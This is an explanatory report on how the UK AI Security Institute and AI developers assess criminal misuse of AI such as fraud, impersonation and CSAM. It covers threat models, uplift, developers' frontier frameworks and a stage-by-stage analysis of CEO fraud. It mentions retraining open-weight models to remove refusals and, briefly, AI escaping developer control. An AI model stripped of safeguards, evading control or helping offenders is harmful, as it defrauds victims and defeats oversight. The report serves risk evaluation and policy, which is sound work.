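# How government AI institutes assess fraud, impersonation, child sexual abuse material and other criminal uses of AI

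## Government AI institutes and their work on crime

Government AI institutes are public bodies that study and test advanced AI. The UK opened the first one in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Its researchers test AI models (the trained systems underneath products such as ChatGPT and Claude), often before companies release them, and share their findings with policymakers and the companies. AISI says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until the summer of 2026, when the government decided to break up the department and make the Cabinet Office responsible for the institute, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

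Part of AISI's work concerns criminal misuse, the use of AI to commit or support crimes such as fraud, the impersonation of real people and the making of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). AI companies' own policies on severe risks mostly leave these crimes out, and there is little evidence from elsewhere. In the AISI study *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) write that evidence is scarce because criminals design their activity to escape detection and because published incident reports rarely identify the AI model involved or describe how its defences performed.

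AISI has no power to order a company to do anything. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government wrote that the new body was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and would take no responsibility for decisions to release one. The government justified creating the institute by arguing that most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that built them, to no common standard, and that nobody outside could verify the results. It added that only a state can run tests bearing on national security, because they draw on very sensitive knowledge. That argument applies more to chemical weapons than to romance scams. For ordinary crime, the nearest equivalent to that knowledge is what police forces know about how offenders work. Testing for CSAM also raises the legal problem of handling the images at all.

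### Threat models, uplift and safeguards

Researchers start from a threat model because a claim such as "AI will help fraudsters" is too vague to test. The threat model describes who the actor might be, their goal, the steps they would take towards it, where AI would help, and the harm that would result.

CEO impersonation, one of the three crimes in the study by Mai and colleagues, is a simple example. The actor works alone and has no technical skills. The goal is to get an employee to send company money to the wrong account. The actor picks a company, learns about the people in it, poses as a senior executive and persuades the employee to pay. AI might help with the impersonation if the actor writes poor English and the model writes it well. The harm is the money lost, which averages more than £10,000 a case in UK data.

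The fourth part of such an account requires most of the effort. An offender who already writes well gains little from a fluent email, but might gain more from faster research into the company. Until someone writes down which kind of help the model is expected to give, a tester does not know what to ask it for or which answers should cause concern.

Uplift is the extra help an offender gets from an AI system compared with a baseline, which is what they could do without it. If a model only repeats what a quick web search would find, the uplift is close to nil. The choice of baseline affects the result, because the same answer could count as uplift over web search but offer nothing new to somebody who already buys from criminal forums. In *Our Research Agenda*, its 2025 statement of priorities, the AI Security Institute set out to find where models add significantly to what is possible with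 the internet or the dark web, which is reached through special software and includes sites that trade in criminal goods. Mai and colleagues used a weaker baseline, a stand-in for ordinary web search that experts helped to calibrate.

Uplift is also different from compliance, which is only whether the model answers. In its early crime tests, the AI Security Institute (AISI) put a large set of criminal and borderline questions to various models and graded each reply as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. A high share of substantial replies showed that a model would answer such questions, but not that its answers would make anyone better at a crime such as embezzlement. AISI listed "compliance only" among the limits of those tests.

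Whether a model complies with a harmful request depends heavily on its safeguards, the measures that stop a model or service from helping with harm. A developer can train the model to refuse such requests, put filters around it, or monitor accounts for signs of abuse. These safeguards are easiest to maintain while the model stays on the developer's own computers.

An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers produced by training, are available for anyone to download. Users can then retrain the model and run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot filter or monitor its use. Some people retrain these models to remove their refusals, producing what are commonly called uncensored models. AISI's agenda describes many safeguards as largely infeasible once the weights are public. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* says the International AI Safety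 Report 2026, an expert review of the field, similarly found that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace.

The choice of model therefore also belongs in the threat model when testing AI for criminal uses, because an offender can pick whichever model is more useful. A test on a company's public chatbot measures the system's capabilities and the company's safeguards together, while a test on an uncensored model comes much closer to measuring capability alone.

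### How the UK institute came to study crime

The UK's AI Safety Institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small government team that had spent four months learning to evaluate the most advanced models. Rishi Sunak's government made it permanent on 2 November 2023, the closing day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and agreed partnerships with the American AI Safety Institute and the government of Singapore. The announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, promised work on "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI.

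The UK institute's founding paper mentioned crime only briefly. It named four areas for early testing: capabilities that could be used for good or harm, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. "Cyber-criminality" appeared under the first, in a list with biology, chemistry, persuasion, disinformation and the acquisition of weapons. The paper gave more space to bias. Under effects on society, the UK government committed the institute to investigating biased outputs and systemic discrimination.

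The UK institute's priorities changed on 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary in the Labour government, renamed it the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also announced a new criminal misuse team to work jointly with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. It gave one example of the team's research, the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images, and linked this to plans for a law against owning AI tools optimised for that purpose.

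In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) added that he had instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models, open or closed, wherever they came from. He was writing about security in general, but the instruction matters a good deal for crime because an institute that tested only cooperative American companies' models would miss those whose safeguards are easiest to remove.

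The same press release ruled out any focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Kyle's letter explained that other programmes in his department already dealt with these matters, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds work on discrimination in AI systems. He said on the day that the institute's work would stay the same, and in a written statement that the UK Parliament published as *AI Security Institute* (2025), he described the security priorities as the ones the team had always focused on. This is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, which set a broader remit, though it may fairly describe how the researchers had been spending their time.

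The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports objections from two organisations. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut out bias, and that it was unclear whether anyone still planned to deal with the harms the government's institute had once promised to tackle. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics in AI development. In a longer version of his remarks, in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, Birtwistle accepted that dealing with national security risks is an essential duty of any government.

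The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* discusses AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, warned that superficial checks carried out in the name of security could clear AI systems for military use before they were ready. She wanted safety evaluation insulated from industry partnerships. That demand also applies to AISI's work on crime, because AISI relies on AI companies for early access to their models.

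In the Center for Data Innovation's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), Ayesha Bhatti argued that the institute was still too preoccupied with danger and that the government should have created an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good practice in using AI.

The AI Security Institute was still hiring for its crime team on 3 July 2025, nearly five months after the announcement in Munich. In a post that day, *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*, it advertised for someone to lead the criminal misuse work, and for a research scientist and an engineer to build tests of AI agents and of models that produce sound and images.

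### Six risk domains and the reasons for choosing them

By then AISI had published its research agenda, which techUK (2025), the technology industry's trade association, described as recent on 6 May of that year. The agenda divides the institute's work on specific dangers into six domains:

- cyber misuse, where people use AI to support or carry out malicious activity on or through computer systems
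- dual-use science, where a model's skill at scientific work could also serve an attacker (AISI withholds the details)
- criminal misuse, where people use AI to support or conduct a range of crimes
- autonomous systems, where AI escapes control or does harm without meaningful human oversight
- societal resilience, which covers the wider effects of AI spreading through the economy and public life
- human influence, where AI manipulates, persuades or deceives people

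The AI Security Institute says it chooses what to work on by looking for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, risks that the most advanced AI especially worsens, and problems that a government-backed research body is best placed to solve.

Crime meets the first of these considerations because there is so much of it. A single romance scam does far less harm than a chemical attack, but Mai and colleagues cite figures showing that romance fraud costs people in the UK £106 million a year. Identity fraud makes up 59% of reported fraud cases. Crime also meets the third consideration, because AISI has access to the Home Office and the police.

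The second consideration is the doubtful one, because much of what worries investigators may not need the most advanced AI. AISI's July 2025 post pointed to models small enough to run on a phone as a likely route for criminals. The agenda describes it as uncertain which kinds of crime AI is most likely to scale up and what the practical consequences would be. On that reading, it was still an open question whether the second consideration applied when the criminal misuse domain began.

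CSAM was the only crime the government gave as an example when it announced the team. The agenda, however, places it outside the six domains, in a sentence about an "emerging area" that the institute was exploring for both proprietary and open-source models. Criminal misuse as a whole also has a low profile in the institute's public description of its work. The AI Security Institute now gives seven research areas as examples, including cyber misuse, human influence and societal resilience but not criminal misuse. These are only examples, though, and the fraud study came out as recently as February 2026.

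### Where crime ends and hacking begins

Fraud very often involves a computer, so criminal misuse needs to be distinguished from cyber misuse. Criminal misuse here means the deception and abuse of people, such as talking a payroll clerk into changing the bank details for a salary. Changing the same details by exploiting a flaw in the payroll software is breaking into a system, which AISI's cyber research covers.

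Press coverage has sometimes confused the criminal misuse team's work with that of the whole institute. The Independent reported that the new team would tackle chemical weapons and cyberattacks as well as fraud and child sexual abuse. The government's press release had attributed all of this work to the institute, and the agenda places chemical weapons and cyberattacks in their own domains, separate from criminal misuse.

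AISI's own categories also overlap somewhat. Its cyber domain covers the growth of profitable cybercrime, which can easily include fraud. The study by Mai and colleagues has "cybercrime" in its title, and one of its three scenarios, identity theft, may end with the offender taking over a victim's account. The study still falls outside the cyber domain, because the researchers asked the models for help with researching people, impersonating someone and winning trust.

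## What developers' frontier frameworks cover and leave out

The large AI developers publish frontier frameworks, in which they name a few severe risks their models might pose, explain how they test for them and set out what they will do if a model reaches a certain level, such as adding safeguards or holding back a release. Companies began writing these frameworks voluntarily in 2023, and California now requires large developers to have one.

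Developers' frontier frameworks mostly leave out fraud, impersonation and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Among the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, only Meta's has a category for scams, and none has one for CSAM. The companies choose which risks to cover using criteria that almost no ordinary crime meets.

### How a framework selects its risks

Meta's April 2026 *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has the most detailed account of the process. Meta's staff hold workshops, with outside experts where relevant, to identify catastrophic outcomes. For each outcome, they write threat scenarios, which describe the chains of events that could cause it, and list the capabilities a model would need to contribute. They then test new models for those capabilities, typically before adding safeguards, and rate the risk as "moderate or lower", "high" or "critical". Meta can release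 a model rated "high" only after safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate.

An outcome has to meet four criteria to enter the framework:

- **Plausible:** there is a causal path to the outcome, and testers can simulate a scenario along it.
- **Catastrophic:** the harm would be large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, with those people or for that cost, without general-purpose AI.
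- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to put it right.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) used a very similar list a year earlier. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible in its dangers. A crime that fails any one of these conditions is excluded. The framework defines "severe" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Three "tracked categories" met all five conditions: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself.

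Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies more on judgement. The company gathers a wide range of possible risks from its own lists and outside research, then picks the areas where it thinks severe harm is most likely. It traces the main routes to that harm and works out the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause it, which become a "critical capability level". It does not quantify "severe". In April 2026 it added a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe. Fraud seems to fit that description, but so far the tier covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that might undermine human control. Google DeepMind says it may add other risks.

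Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the narrowest scope. It defines catastrophic risk as the most severe potential harm from advanced AI, such as existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems." The July 2026 version has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. It has no threshold even for cyberattacks, which Anthropic covers in a separate compliance framework written for California's law.

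### What the frameworks say about crime

| Developer and version | Fraud | Impersonation | CSAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025, and its companion document of May 2026 | No category for people who use AI to defraud others | No category | No category |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | No level; "harmful manipulation" comes closest | No level | No level |
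| Meta, April 2026 | Covers large-scale fraud, extortion and scams | Covers it as one method used in large-scale scams | No outcome |

Microsoft's February 2025 framework tracked weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy, while xAI's August 2025 framework covered loss of control and malicious use, chiefly weapons and cyberattacks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists both companies among nine that set capability thresholds. METR also found that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks specific to a field of use instead of focusing solely on catastrophe.

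Meta's framework puts scams under cybersecurity. The outcome it covers is large-scale casualties or significant financial loss from "scaled long form fraud, extortion, and scams". In Meta's scenario, AI automates work such as choosing victims, writing messages, winning trust and moving the money, all for much less than it costs now. One example is "pig butchering", in which a scammer builds a relationship with someone over weeks or months and then takes their savings, often through a fake investment. Meta watches for capabilities such as laundering money through chains of accounts with little human help and running tens of thousands of realistic accounts across different platforms. Those are operations on the scale of a scam centre, and a lone offender who poses as a chief executive to trick one payroll clerk would fall far below that scale.

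Meta's first framework, from February 2025, covered scams, and the 2026 revision still does. The revision also lowered the threshold for rating a model high or critical. A model previously had to "uniquely enable" a scenario, but now it generally has to "substantially contribute" to one. This matters for fraud because scam centres already operate without advanced AI, so it would be hard to show that any one model was indispensable to them.

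Meta's test for scams is still vague. For hacking, a model stays at the lowest rating if it solves fewer than 75% of simple challenges within ten attempts in every category. For scams, Meta promises to find the biggest bottlenecks in criminal operations, build an evaluation for each relevant capability and then set thresholds. It doesn't say how much money counts as "significant financial loss". It also doesn't explain how scams meet its fourth criterion, even though a wave of fraud takes time and banks can sometimes recover the money. Meta may have the laundering in mind, which makes recovery much harder.

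### Persuasion and manipulation

OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, had a category much closer to fraud. It covered persuasion, meaning a model's ability to get people to change their beliefs or act on what it produces, and scams depend on this. OpenAI removed the category in its 2025 rewrite, saying that persuasion did not fit the new criteria. It said it would deal with the risk through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

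A version of the category returned a year later, in May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced a second document to meet new legal requirements, while keeping the older framework as the foundation of its approach. The new *Frontier Governance Framework* includes "harmful manipulation" among four risk categories, but the examples are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion. The category does not seem aimed at crimes such as romance scams. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory, gives no capability tiers for it, and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

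Google DeepMind (2025) has a broader version, a critical capability level for harmful manipulation that it introduced in September 2025. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Confidence tricks change beliefs and behaviour, but most fall outside the level because they do not cause harm on that scale.

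Google DeepMind has also begun measuring manipulation in experiments with people. In one study (Google DeepMind, 2026), researchers recorded participants' attitudes and then randomly assigned them to a group without AI, a group with AI that was explicitly steered, or a group with AI that was not. They then measured attitudes again and looked at participants' behaviour. A similar design could test whether a model makes a scam more convincing, by measuring uplift against the group without AI. Google DeepMind still describes both the level and its assessment of the risk as exploratory.

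### Romance fraud and the single-incident rule

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, shows most clearly how a definition can exclude crime. It requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, along with summaries of their assessments, and to report serious safety incidents. The statute counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

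- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

OpenAI repeats the numerical test in its governance framework but mentions only deaths, not serious injuries. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, summarises the criminal part of the definition as "autonomous criminal activity such as cyberattacks".

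Mai and colleagues put UK romance fraud at £106 million a year, which is roughly $140 million, or about a seventh of the California threshold.

But the law applies the threshold to each incident, not to a year's total. If, for illustration, each victim lost £10,000, the total would consist of 10,600 separate crimes of about $13,000 each, and the threshold would be some 75,000 times larger than any of them. If AI made romance fraud ten times more common, annual losses would reach about $1.4 billion, but each crime would still cost about $13,000 and the result under the single-incident rule would be the same.

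SB 53's definition covers theft only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A person who uses a chatbot to write love letters to 50 scam victims is supervising it, so their crimes fall outside the definition, however much money they take. An AI agent that ran the same scam by itself would meet that part of the definition.

The rule might cover one kind of fraud. If a criminal group used an autonomous system to take just over $50,000 from each of 20,000 people, the losses would pass $1 billion. The case would then depend on whether a court treated the operation as a single incident or as 20,000.

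OpenAI's threshold is much higher still, at hundreds of billions of dollars. Losses from UK romance fraud would have to grow more than a thousandfold to reach it.

CSAM fits the California definition even less well than fraud does. Making an abuse image destroys no property and is not one of the three kinds of conduct the definition lists, however many images a model produces. Fraud and CSAM are still crimes under other laws, but those laws do not require developers to publish an assessment of how much their models might help offenders.

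### Where developers deal with these crimes

Developers prohibit these criminal uses mainly through their usage policies, which set out what customers may do with a model. Anthropic says it addresses harms outside its scaling policy through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. The usage policy bans fraud, deceptive impersonation and child sexual abuse material, and the company can close an account for a breach.

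Developers back these rules with safeguards such as refusal training and filters. Google DeepMind lists monitoring, account moderation and user verification among the safeguards it may use against severe risks. It says it does not limit its approaches to models that might pose such risks.

Meta (2026) reported in March that its investigators had disabled more than 150,000 accounts linked to scam centres during a joint operation with the FBI, the Thai police and other agencies. Thai police made 21 arrests with the company's help. But these were accounts on Meta's platforms, and the figures do not show how many of the scammers used AI, or whose AI they used. The main public source on misuse of AI services themselves is the threat intelligence reports in which developers describe abuse they have found and stopped.

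Developers have made their most specific commitments on CSAM. In April 2024, two nonprofits, Thorn and All Tech Is Human, announced a set of pledges called Safety by Design. Thorn builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse and has since worked on guidance with AISI. The ten initial signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not xAI. Signatories promised to keep abuse material out of their training data, test models during development for their ability to produce it, release models only after checking them for child safety, and keep working on the problem after release.

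These pledges come closer to a frontier framework than anything the companies have promised on fraud, because they call for testing before release. But they set no common level of risk at which a company must withhold a model. The companies also promise to test only as far as the law allows, and in many countries making such images is a crime even for testers.

The difference between a framework and a usage policy matters for fraud because a usage policy mainly puts duties on the customer, while a framework requires the developer to run tests, judge the results and act on them. Meta, for example, makes its chief AI officer responsible for the process and promises a public report with each frontier release. Action can also follow quickly. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI told the public about its Astra model the day after concluding that it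 could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's framework would not have required it to do anything if the same tests had shown that Astra was extraordinarily good at romance scams.

### Whether crime belongs in a separate system

The best reason for keeping ordinary crime out of the frameworks is that a developer can still limit the damage after releasing a model. If the model turns out to write very good scam messages, the developer can spot the pattern, ban the accounts and retrain the model, although some people will lose money in the meantime. Closing an account is useless once a model has helped somebody spread a dangerous pathogen, so developers have to check for that risk before they release the model.

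Meta uses similar reasoning to leave harms that are gradual or can be partly remedied to its other safety processes, though it accepts that they are serious. Google DeepMind likewise recommends against security measures for manipulation that would substantially slow innovation, because it expects the harm to come more slowly than in other domains and thinks society could defend itself.

Any capable language model can write a persuasive letter, so a framework that blocked a release for that reason would block nearly every release. The developer would probably soon weaken the rule.

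But many small harms can add up to a severe one. The £106 million covers only one type of fraud in one country, and as the California example shows, even a tenfold increase would not count under a rule applied to each incident separately. Some of these harms are also irreversible for the victims. Once an image of a child's abuse is circulating, it is practically impossible to withdraw, even if the developer retrains the model that made it.

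The argument about second chances also assumes that the developer still controls the model. With an open-weight model there is no account to ban.

The weak point of the adding-up argument is that nobody knows how much of the £106 million involved AI, let alone one company's model. If romance fraud rose by a fifth next year, OpenAI could not work out its model's share of the increase, and it certainly could not have predicted that share before release. A limit based on total losses would therefore be very hard to apply. It would be more workable to base the limit on what a model can do, such as run thousands of fake accounts without help, which is roughly what Meta has proposed.

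On balance, the case for a separate system is fairly strong for models that stay on a developer's own servers, if the monitoring is good, and weak for open-weight models. It is also only a case against letting fraud block a release, so a company could still test every major model for its usefulness to fraudsters and publish the results.

### What the EU code adds

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk partly by a model's reach and by its foreseeable effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, where these can spread at scale. It does not require the harm to come from a single incident, so thousands of small frauds could, in principle, fit the definition.

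The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Every company that signs its safety chapter must assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also list other risks their model could pose to the public interests in the Act, then use the model's capabilities and the available evidence to decide which are systemic. Those risks need the same analysis and safeguards as the named four. The code's examples of further risks to consider include child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

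So far this wider search has made little visible difference. OpenAI and Google both signed the code, and OpenAI's governance framework covers only the four named risks. Google DeepMind's list is nearly the same, with AI research and misalignment in place of loss of control, and the company says it continues to look for new domains. Meta refused to sign, and its framework has no category for manipulation, but it is the only one of the four to cover scams.

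Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind explains in its framework why fraud and CSAM did not qualify. OpenAI describes its document as a public summary of the one it keeps for the EU, so the full version may give the reasons. Readers of the published text cannot tell whether OpenAI judged these crimes too small or never examined them.

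## How the UK institute turns a crime into a threat model

The fullest public account of how AISI builds a threat model is the fraud study by Mai and colleagues. Their method has five steps: identifying what new models can do, mapping how the crime unfolds, choosing specific scenarios, writing the prompts and writing the scoring rules. The first three steps produce the threat model, and the last two turn it into a test. Experts from law enforcement and government policy check the work along the way.

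### Starting with what new models can do

Mai and colleagues began with the technology because criminals have a long record of adapting new tools. They read model cards (developers' descriptions of their models), research papers and reports on consumer trends to find out which features an offender could access. For text models, they chose extended reasoning and web search.

In its July 2025 post on future crime, the AI Security Institute named the three fast-improving abilities that concern it most. Models that generate realistic sound, images and video make deception more convincing, even in a live exchange with the victim. Models that plan and reason well, especially with web search, could help an offender design and adapt an attack. AI agents, which take actions on their own, could keep a large criminal operation running without supervision. The fraud study covers only planning and reasoning.

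A new AI capability matters only if it helps with something the crime depends on. In its research agenda, the AI Security Institute plans to break its risk models down into "load bearing activities" to find the capabilities most likely to help offenders significantly. The agenda doesn't define the phrase, but it presumably means the activities that the rest of the crime depends on. A romance scam, for example, depends on the victim's trust, so an AI system that made it easy to keep up weeks of affectionate conversation would matter more than one that drew slightly better profile pictures. In the fraud study, the researchers used a simpler version of this idea, asking for each scenario which parts of the crime do most to raise its success rate.

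### Crime scripts

Finding those activities requires writing out the steps of the crime in order, which criminologists call crime script analysis. The method dates from 1994, when Derek Cornish borrowed the idea of a script from cognitive science in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention*. In cognitive science, a script meant a person's knowledge of a routine. The script for eating in a restaurant, for example, is to go in, wait for a table, read the menu, order, eat, pay and leave. Cornish argued that crimes have routines too, and that the central act is only one part of them. A mugging on the subway starts with preparations somewhere else and may end with the mugger getting rid of jewellery and credit cards.

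Cornish proposed a "universal script", a general sequence of stages from preparation through the main action to the aftermath and exit. An investigator fills in the stages for a particular crime, and any stage left empty shows a gap in the investigator's knowledge. Without such a framework, people tend to study the stages that matter for their own jobs. Cornish's example was professional car theft, where the police may focus more on how thieves disguise stolen cars, which helps with detection, than on information that could prevent the thefts.

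He designed the method for crime prevention, so each step in a script is a point where someone could obstruct the offender. AISI uses the same kind of breakdown to look for steps where a model could help the offender. Mai and colleagues cite four sources for their stages, and two are crime script studies, one on fraud against businesses and one on romance scams. They don't use the term "crime script" themselves.

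Crime scripting is popular but has few fixed rules, so two competent teams could easily write different scripts for the same fraud. Hashem Dehghanniri and Hervé Borrion's *Crime scripting* (2021) reviewed more than 100 scripts published between 1994 and 2018. In another paper, they complained that there was little information about how to make a script, and that no publication described the whole process. Ekblom and Gill's *Rewriting the Script* (2015) called the method's conceptual foundation "rather unclear" and too narrow for the research it now has to support.

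### Six stages and the Fraud Act

Mai and colleagues divide fraud into six stages, which they call the misuse lifecycle:

1. **Planning and preparation:** the offender decides on an aim, a method and a type of victim, and gathers the necessary tools.
2. **Reconnaissance:** the offender collects information about the target and looks for weaknesses.
3. **Falsification:** the offender creates a false identity, document, profile or website.
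4. **Engagement and execution:** the offender contacts the victim, wins their trust and gets them to hand over money or information.
5. **Evasion:** the offender changes tactics to avoid detection, partly by learning from earlier attempts.
6. **Scaling:** the offender uses more channels to reach more people.

The researchers matched these stages to section 2 of the Fraud Act 2006, which covers fraud by false representation. A person commits this offence by dishonestly making a representation they know is or might be untrue or misleading, intending to make a gain or to cause someone a loss or a risk of loss. The intended gain or loss must be in money or other property, but it doesn't have to happen, according to the Home Office's explanatory notes to the Act, so someone who emails a payroll clerk posing as the chief executive to get money has committed fraud even if the clerk deletes the email.

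The core of the offence therefore falls under falsification, when the offender prepares the lie, and engagement, when the offender tells it. Planning corresponds to sections 6 and 7, which make it a crime to possess, make or supply articles for use in fraud. Section 8 extends "article" to programs and electronic data. The Home Office's examples include computer templates for blank utility bills and draft letters for advance-fee fraud, in which the victim pays up front for something that never arrives. A scam letter that a fraudster gets from a chatbot would seem to fit that description.

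The reconnaissance, evasion and scaling stages have a weaker basis in the Act and draw more on research into how fraudsters work. Reading about a company's finance staff is not fraud, and section 2 applies whether someone tells one lie or many. Mai and colleagues say they found the law useful because it focuses on actions and intent rather than specific methods, so it can still apply when methods change. The Act places no limit on how someone expresses a false representation, so a cloned voice can count as one, just as a forged letter can. The Act does not cover fraud in Scotland.

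AISI left out the Act's two other forms of fraud. Section 3 covers dishonestly failing to disclose information when there is a legal duty to do so, such as a heart condition on an application for life insurance. Section 4 covers abuse of a position of trust, such as a carer misusing an elderly person's bank account. Mai and colleagues say these offences "centre on human interactions and are unlikely to benefit from AI".

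That reason is only half convincing, since romance scams also centre on human interactions. A better reason would be that the carer's advantage is access to the account, which no model can supply. But an employee who steals from an employer may need help hiding the theft. AISI's earlier crime tests included a question about concealing embezzlement from auditors. Embezzlement can fall under section 4, so the institute evidently once thought such help was worth testing.

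### Choosing three crimes

To choose scenarios, the researchers compared real incidents recorded in databases. They looked at whether the target was a person or an organisation, what the offender wanted, how long the contact lasted, how the offender reached the victim and how much technical skill the crime required without AI. After advice from law enforcement and policy experts, they chose romance scams, CEO impersonation and identity theft. The AI Security Institute's summary of the study, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, lists real-world prevalence and potential impact as the reasons.

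The £106 million figure for romance fraud comes from the City of London Police, which leads on fraud nationally. It covers 9,449 reports in the 2024/25 financial year, with an average loss of £11,222, according to Greenberg's *UK Victims Lost £106M in Romance Scams Last Year*. Report Fraud's *Romance fraud costs UK victims £102 million as cases rise sharply* gives slightly lower losses for the calendar year 2025 but more reports, 10,784. Investigators have noticed more AI-generated images and messages, though Report Fraud does not say how many. Banks collect their own data and recorded their highest ever losses from romance scams in 2025, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*.

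The evidence for CEO impersonation is much weaker. AISI's average loss per case originally comes from Lloyds Bank data for 2023. Money Wellness' *Impersonation scams are on the rise* gives the average as £10,918, the highest for any impersonation scam, but says the crime is less common than the others. Losses have since fallen to a record low, which UK Finance attributes to banks' investment in prevention and better customer awareness.

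The 59% figure for identity theft comes from Cifas, a fraud prevention service whose members record cases in a shared database. Which?'s *ID fraud is on the rise with criminals using AI* reports the 2024 numbers as almost 250,000 of 421,000 cases. The proportion was the same in the first half of 2026, according to Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026). But it covers only cases recorded in that database. Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026) counts just over 444,000 cases for 2025, while UK Finance counts 4.06 million cases of payment fraud that year, treating each defrauded card or account as a case.

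AISI's three figures are a total, an average and a proportion, so they aren't comparable and can't establish that these were the three most important frauds to test. CEO impersonation has a high average loss but would rank low by frequency. Losses from purchase scams and investment scams also reached record levels in 2025, but neither has its own scenario. Mai and colleagues acknowledge that they left out more common types of fraud, such as document forgery, which accounts for 30% of false applications for bank accounts.

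The better argument for the selection is its variety. A romance scammer works on one person for weeks or months, while someone posing as a chief executive needs an employee to act quickly. Identity theft, at least in AISI's version, involves more technical work. If a model helps with only one of these, the researchers learn something about the kind of help it can give.

But the choice will go out of date. Lloyds (2026) found that reports of fraudsters posing as the tax authority rose 63% in the year to June 2026, while impersonation scams overall fell 3%.

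### CEO impersonation, stage by stage

The researchers wrote nine scenario variants, one for each combination of three crimes and three types of offender. The types are a lone offender with limited technical skills, a lone offender who knows programming or cybersecurity, and an organised group whose members may have specialised roles.

AISI has not published its view of where AI helps in each one, but its definitions of the stages are enough to outline CEO impersonation, starting with the lone offender who has few technical skills.

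This person may not know how companies approve payments. A chatbot can explain it, but so can any introduction to bookkeeping, so the uplift in planning is small. Reconnaissance mainly takes patience, because much of the information about a company's staff is public. A model with web search might collect in minutes what would otherwise take an afternoon.

AI most clearly helps with falsification, where a model can supply the fluent English that the offender may lack. But fluent English doesn't make the message look as if it came from the executive's account, which the offender also needs.

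Once the employee replies, the offender needs inside knowledge of the company. A model can draft a quick and confident answer, but without information about what the real chief executive said in Monday's meeting. The employee can also phone the executive to check, and a model that only produces text can't help the offender with a phone call.

Evasion requires some knowledge of what makes a bank or a finance department stop a payment. Banks have good reason to keep this secret, so a model trained on public text can probably offer only general advice. Scaling mostly takes time, because each new company requires its own research and writing. A chatbot shortens that work, and a capable agent might do it for many companies at once.

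An offender with technical skills can already handle more of the falsification and could automate some of the scaling, so AI would add less at those stages, though they may still want help with the writing. An organised group might already have a researcher, a good writer and a programmer, so the main benefit of AI would be paying fewer people. That could increase the number of frauds considerably without enabling the group to do anything new. Mai and colleagues cite research that criticises capability tests because these tests can overlook lower costs and easier entry into crime.

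AI seems to help offenders most when they lack time or fluency, and least when they lack inside information or someone's trust. The fall in CEO fraud losses is consistent with this. They reached a record low when anyone could get a chatbot to write a polished email, so the fraud probably didn't depend mainly on the writing. AI may also have helped the fraudsters, with better checks by banks and employers more than offsetting that help.

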